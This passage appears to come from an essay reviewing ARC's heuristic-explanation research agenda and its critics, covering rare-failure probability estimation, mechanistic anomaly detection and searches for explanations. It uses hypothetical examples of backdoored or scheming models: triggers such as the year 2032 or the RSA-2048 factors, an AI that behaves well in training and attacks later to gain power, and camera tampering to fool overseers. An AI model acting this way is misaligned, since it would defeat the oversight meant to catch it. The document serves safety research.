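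Learning the input distribution from data and deducing the rest can even be more accurate than sampling the network's outputs. Suppose a network returns 1 when its single input exceeds 3, and the inputs follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0. The output is 1 about 0.135 percent of the time. If we run the network on 10,000 sampled inputs and count the 1s, our estimate will typically be off by about 27 percent. If we use the same inputs only to estimate the mean, and calculate the rest, the typical error is about 3 percent. The gain depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If extreme inputs are more common than they would be under a bell curve, the calculated answer will be wrong however many inputs we collect.

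Models that use tools depend on still more of the world. One that runs code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, and one that searches the web relies on what people have written there. ARC used to answer that an explanation needs to include only as much as the model knows. Matolcsi couldn't reconcile this with the aim of explaining the model's real success rate rather than its beliefs about its success. The 2026 plan is to learn facts such as "the calculator gives correct results" from data, with flexible machine learning methods, until the facts are enough to predict the model's performance. They should then cover at least everything the model could have learned.

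Some everyday explanations also appeal to goals. We expect food in a shop because its employees are competent and their job is to fill the shelves. We could similarly explain the behavior of an AI guarding a diamond by its competence and its goal of having the cameras show the diamond in place. This explanation fits an honest guard and a thief who has tampered with the cameras equally well. Matolcsi never learned how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow. The 2026 reply addresses only the case in which one AI builds another, and accepts that people will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned.

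### Checking the estimates

Anyone can check an estimate of a network's average output by sampling, but not an estimate for the rare or unfamiliar cases that ARC cares about most. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Failures that are extremely rare in testing can become much more common when the inputs change.

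Matolcsi doubts that ARC could estimate such probabilities reliably. Suppose a model becomes dangerous if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If we presume independence, all three occur together in 8 prompts per trillion. If the same prompts always have all three, they occur together in 200 million per trillion, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so we can't find it in the weights unless training happened to store it there.

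ARC holds that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own information. This standard is reasonable if the danger is a scheming model, which can't base a plan on a coincidence it has no information about. The standard is less helpful against accidental failures, since a model usually has no information about what will trigger its own misbehavior.

Even a perfect estimator may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano gives the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factor. Any distribution of inputs that people can construct today gives the correct factors a vanishingly small probability, so the estimated chance of catastrophe would be just as small. Training the model to reduce that estimate would hardly change what it does when it sees the factors. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that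 the worst case will need something more sophisticated but has no proposal yet.

ARC also wants to train models to lower the estimated chance of catastrophe. An adversary network would search for kinds of input on which the estimate is relatively high. The estimate wouldn't have to match how often the model fails in actual use. But Matolcsi points out that the estimator would have to be very reliable, because training against a flawed measure can improve the score without improving the model's behavior.

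People can test an estimator on events that are rare but still countable, as Wu and colleagues did with random networks, and then trust it on rarer ones. That step is risky. Cramér's model, for example, gives nearly the right number of primes but is wrong about how unevenly they can cluster. The risk may be greater for trained networks, because training against an estimate may push a network toward behavior that the estimate doesn't account for.

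ARC's other intended use, mechanistic anomaly detection, doesn't even have a correct answer to compare with. It involves looking for strange events inside a network without knowing in advance what bad behavior will look like (Filan 2023, an interview with Xu). In the diamond example, we would first explain why the cameras normally show the diamond in place, then raise an alarm if they ever showed it for a different reason, such as tampering.

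Matolcsi asks what counts as a different reason. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never happened in training, and the AI defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but hardly for the usual reason, so an honest AI might set off the alarm. Conversely, a scheming AI that behaves well in training and attacks later may do both for the same reason, to gain power. Winer wrote in 2026 that he couldn't begin to say how the method would work, and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. Deciding whether two events happened for the same reason is the kind of judgment that the common-sense formalisms failed to capture, and running the network doesn't settle it.

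### Finding explanations by optimization

Cyc's staff wrote down common sense by hand for decades, whereas a program would search for the explanations ARC wants. This search would need a computing budget and a measure of how good an explanation is.

Matolcsi thought ARC had no good way to decide how the search should allocate its budget, a problem he calls capacity allocation. Suppose a model uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but does not connect them. A measure that rewards deep explanations would favor deriving both from gravity. The search might then use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before reaching the parts of the model that could hide deception. A measure that doesn't reward deep explanations might leave "the model behaves nicely" unexplained.

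A defender of the agenda answered that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A network learns, without being told, to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to derive facts about falling apples and pears from something more general, because doing so reduces its errors. A search for explanations might inherit these choices. Matolcsi replied that training only has to find whatever improves performance, whereas the search must reliably explain scheming, which may be irrelevant to performance, without wasting effort on everything else that is irrelevant to it.

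ARC had also considered working backward from a slow but trustworthy model that could judge whether a given action was catastrophic. The search would then concentrate on the parts of the fast model that affect the verdict. Matolcsi's counterexample pairs a strong chess network with a program that examines every possible continuation of the game. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to parts of the exhaustive search.

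By 2026 ARC no longer expected to need capacity allocation for explaining networks. It now imagines a family of estimators, one for each computing budget *m*. For a random network, the explanation can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, a single explanation of about the same size should be enough for typical questions, though a very specific one that takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of advice. The explanation describes the structure that training put into the network, regardless of the question. An estimator with a larger *m* works out unstructured details when they matter. Only choosing which facts to learn about the data still involves dividing up a budget.

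This removes Matolcsi's question of what to explain, but it requires capturing all the structure the model has learned. The researcher who wrote the 2026 reply accepts that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious, but thinks it also makes the later steps more plausible.

Christiano is least sure of the bet that a search can find such explanations. In *Returning to ARC* he puts the odds at "less than 50-50". He thinks it is worth trying because mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of surprising phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights step by step, now finds much more complex phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too.

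Matolcsi describes a case that fits this history badly. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that one exists for every size divisible by 4, but people at ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument for this conjecture and found none. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that nobody has found. Winer concedes that ARC's ideas about describing structure are "half-baked" and that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He would regard continued failure on toy examples as "a huge red flag".

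### A language that comes with the problem

Halpern and Koller showed that default answers depend on how someone describes the situation. A network seems to avoid this difficulty because it comes with its own description. Everyone who starts from the same weights has the same units and connections, whereas the two robots' sensors gave them different vocabularies.

But people can write the same function as many different networks, just as they can write z as AND(z, z), and an estimator may start with a different answer for each network. An argument that the networks compute the same function can remove the difference between these answers, so the dependence on representation is a limited problem as long as such arguments are easy to find.

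Cryptography suggests that explanations of some computations may be impossible to find. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting any program so that no fast observer can learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. If someone could obfuscate a network this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. The trade-off resembles Halpern and Koller's. An estimator that can't tell how a network was originally written can't give answers that depend on the original form, and has little to work with except the network's behavior.

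ARC hopes to get around this by building its explanations during training, so the estimator needs the circuit's history as well as the finished circuit. Matolcsi points out that a company may only be refining a base model it finished earlier, in which case ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch.

The problem of choosing a language also comes back once data is involved. One of Winer's examples of a usable starting assumption is a bell curve whose mean is equally likely to lie anywhere on the number line. This assumption means something different for response times in seconds than for their logarithms, as in Bertrand's chord problem. With a large sample, the starting assumption about the mean hardly matters, but people can still disagree about which quantity follows a bell curve, and the estimated probabilities of rare events depend heavily on that. ARC's preference for simple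 facts has the same weakness, since "grue" is simple in a language that contains the word. ARC can reply that it will use whatever notion of simplicity machine learning uses in practice, much as Goodman relied on the predicates people had used before.

A reader of Christiano's announcement also objected that the weights don't determine which differences in behavior matter. Following an instruction literally can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts about the people involved. ARC's plan requires someone to supply a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda. So although a circuit fixes the language for describing the computation, people still have to choose a language for describing the data and stating their question.

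### Are statistical and logical arguments one subject?

A researcher who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial thought that the agenda rested on a confusion. Statistical arguments presume independence and simple distributions, while logical arguments proceed by proof. ARC seemed to want one language that included both, and offered the heuristic argument about twin primes as an example. The researcher thought that this argument merely used the two kinds of reasoning side by side. Chemists and information theorists both study DNA, but that is no evidence for a theory that unites their fields.

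The critic later withdrew the blanket objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits and five output bits never returns 00000. A random function would return it on about one input in 32, so this would be an astronomical coincidence. The reason could be statistical. If the last output bit depends on only three input bits, a random function of those bits returns 1 in all eight cases with probability 1/256, which would rule out 00000. The reason could also be a mathematical truth, for example if a component returns 1 as long as it finds no violation of the Riemann hypothesis. A list of reasons for surprising behavior in circuits would have to include both kinds.

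The critic still believed that some surprising properties will have reasons nobody can prove, and that others will have reasons nobody can find without a secret key. The critic also still thought the twin primes were a misleading introduction to the idea, and saw no results yet showing that the field was productive. The critic had once sketched a proof that, under some assumptions, logic "plus heuristic arguments" could never be more than ordinary logic, perhaps with some extra axioms. This now seemed less damaging, because equations in whole numbers can encode any logical sentence, and number theorists still have useful methods specific to such equations.

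ARC's results support part of the original charge. The condition of respect for proofs requires statistics and logic to fit together. Cumulant propagation failed this condition, and ARC later dropped the condition. Matolcsi reports that ARC has also put off creating a formal language for heuristic arguments in mathematics at large. He found that prospect frightening because mathematicians have used such arguments for so long without one. The ARC researcher who replied to him in 2025 described a narrower goal, a framework "well-developed enough that we can convincingly apply it to neural networks", and basically agreed that even this was extremely ambitious.
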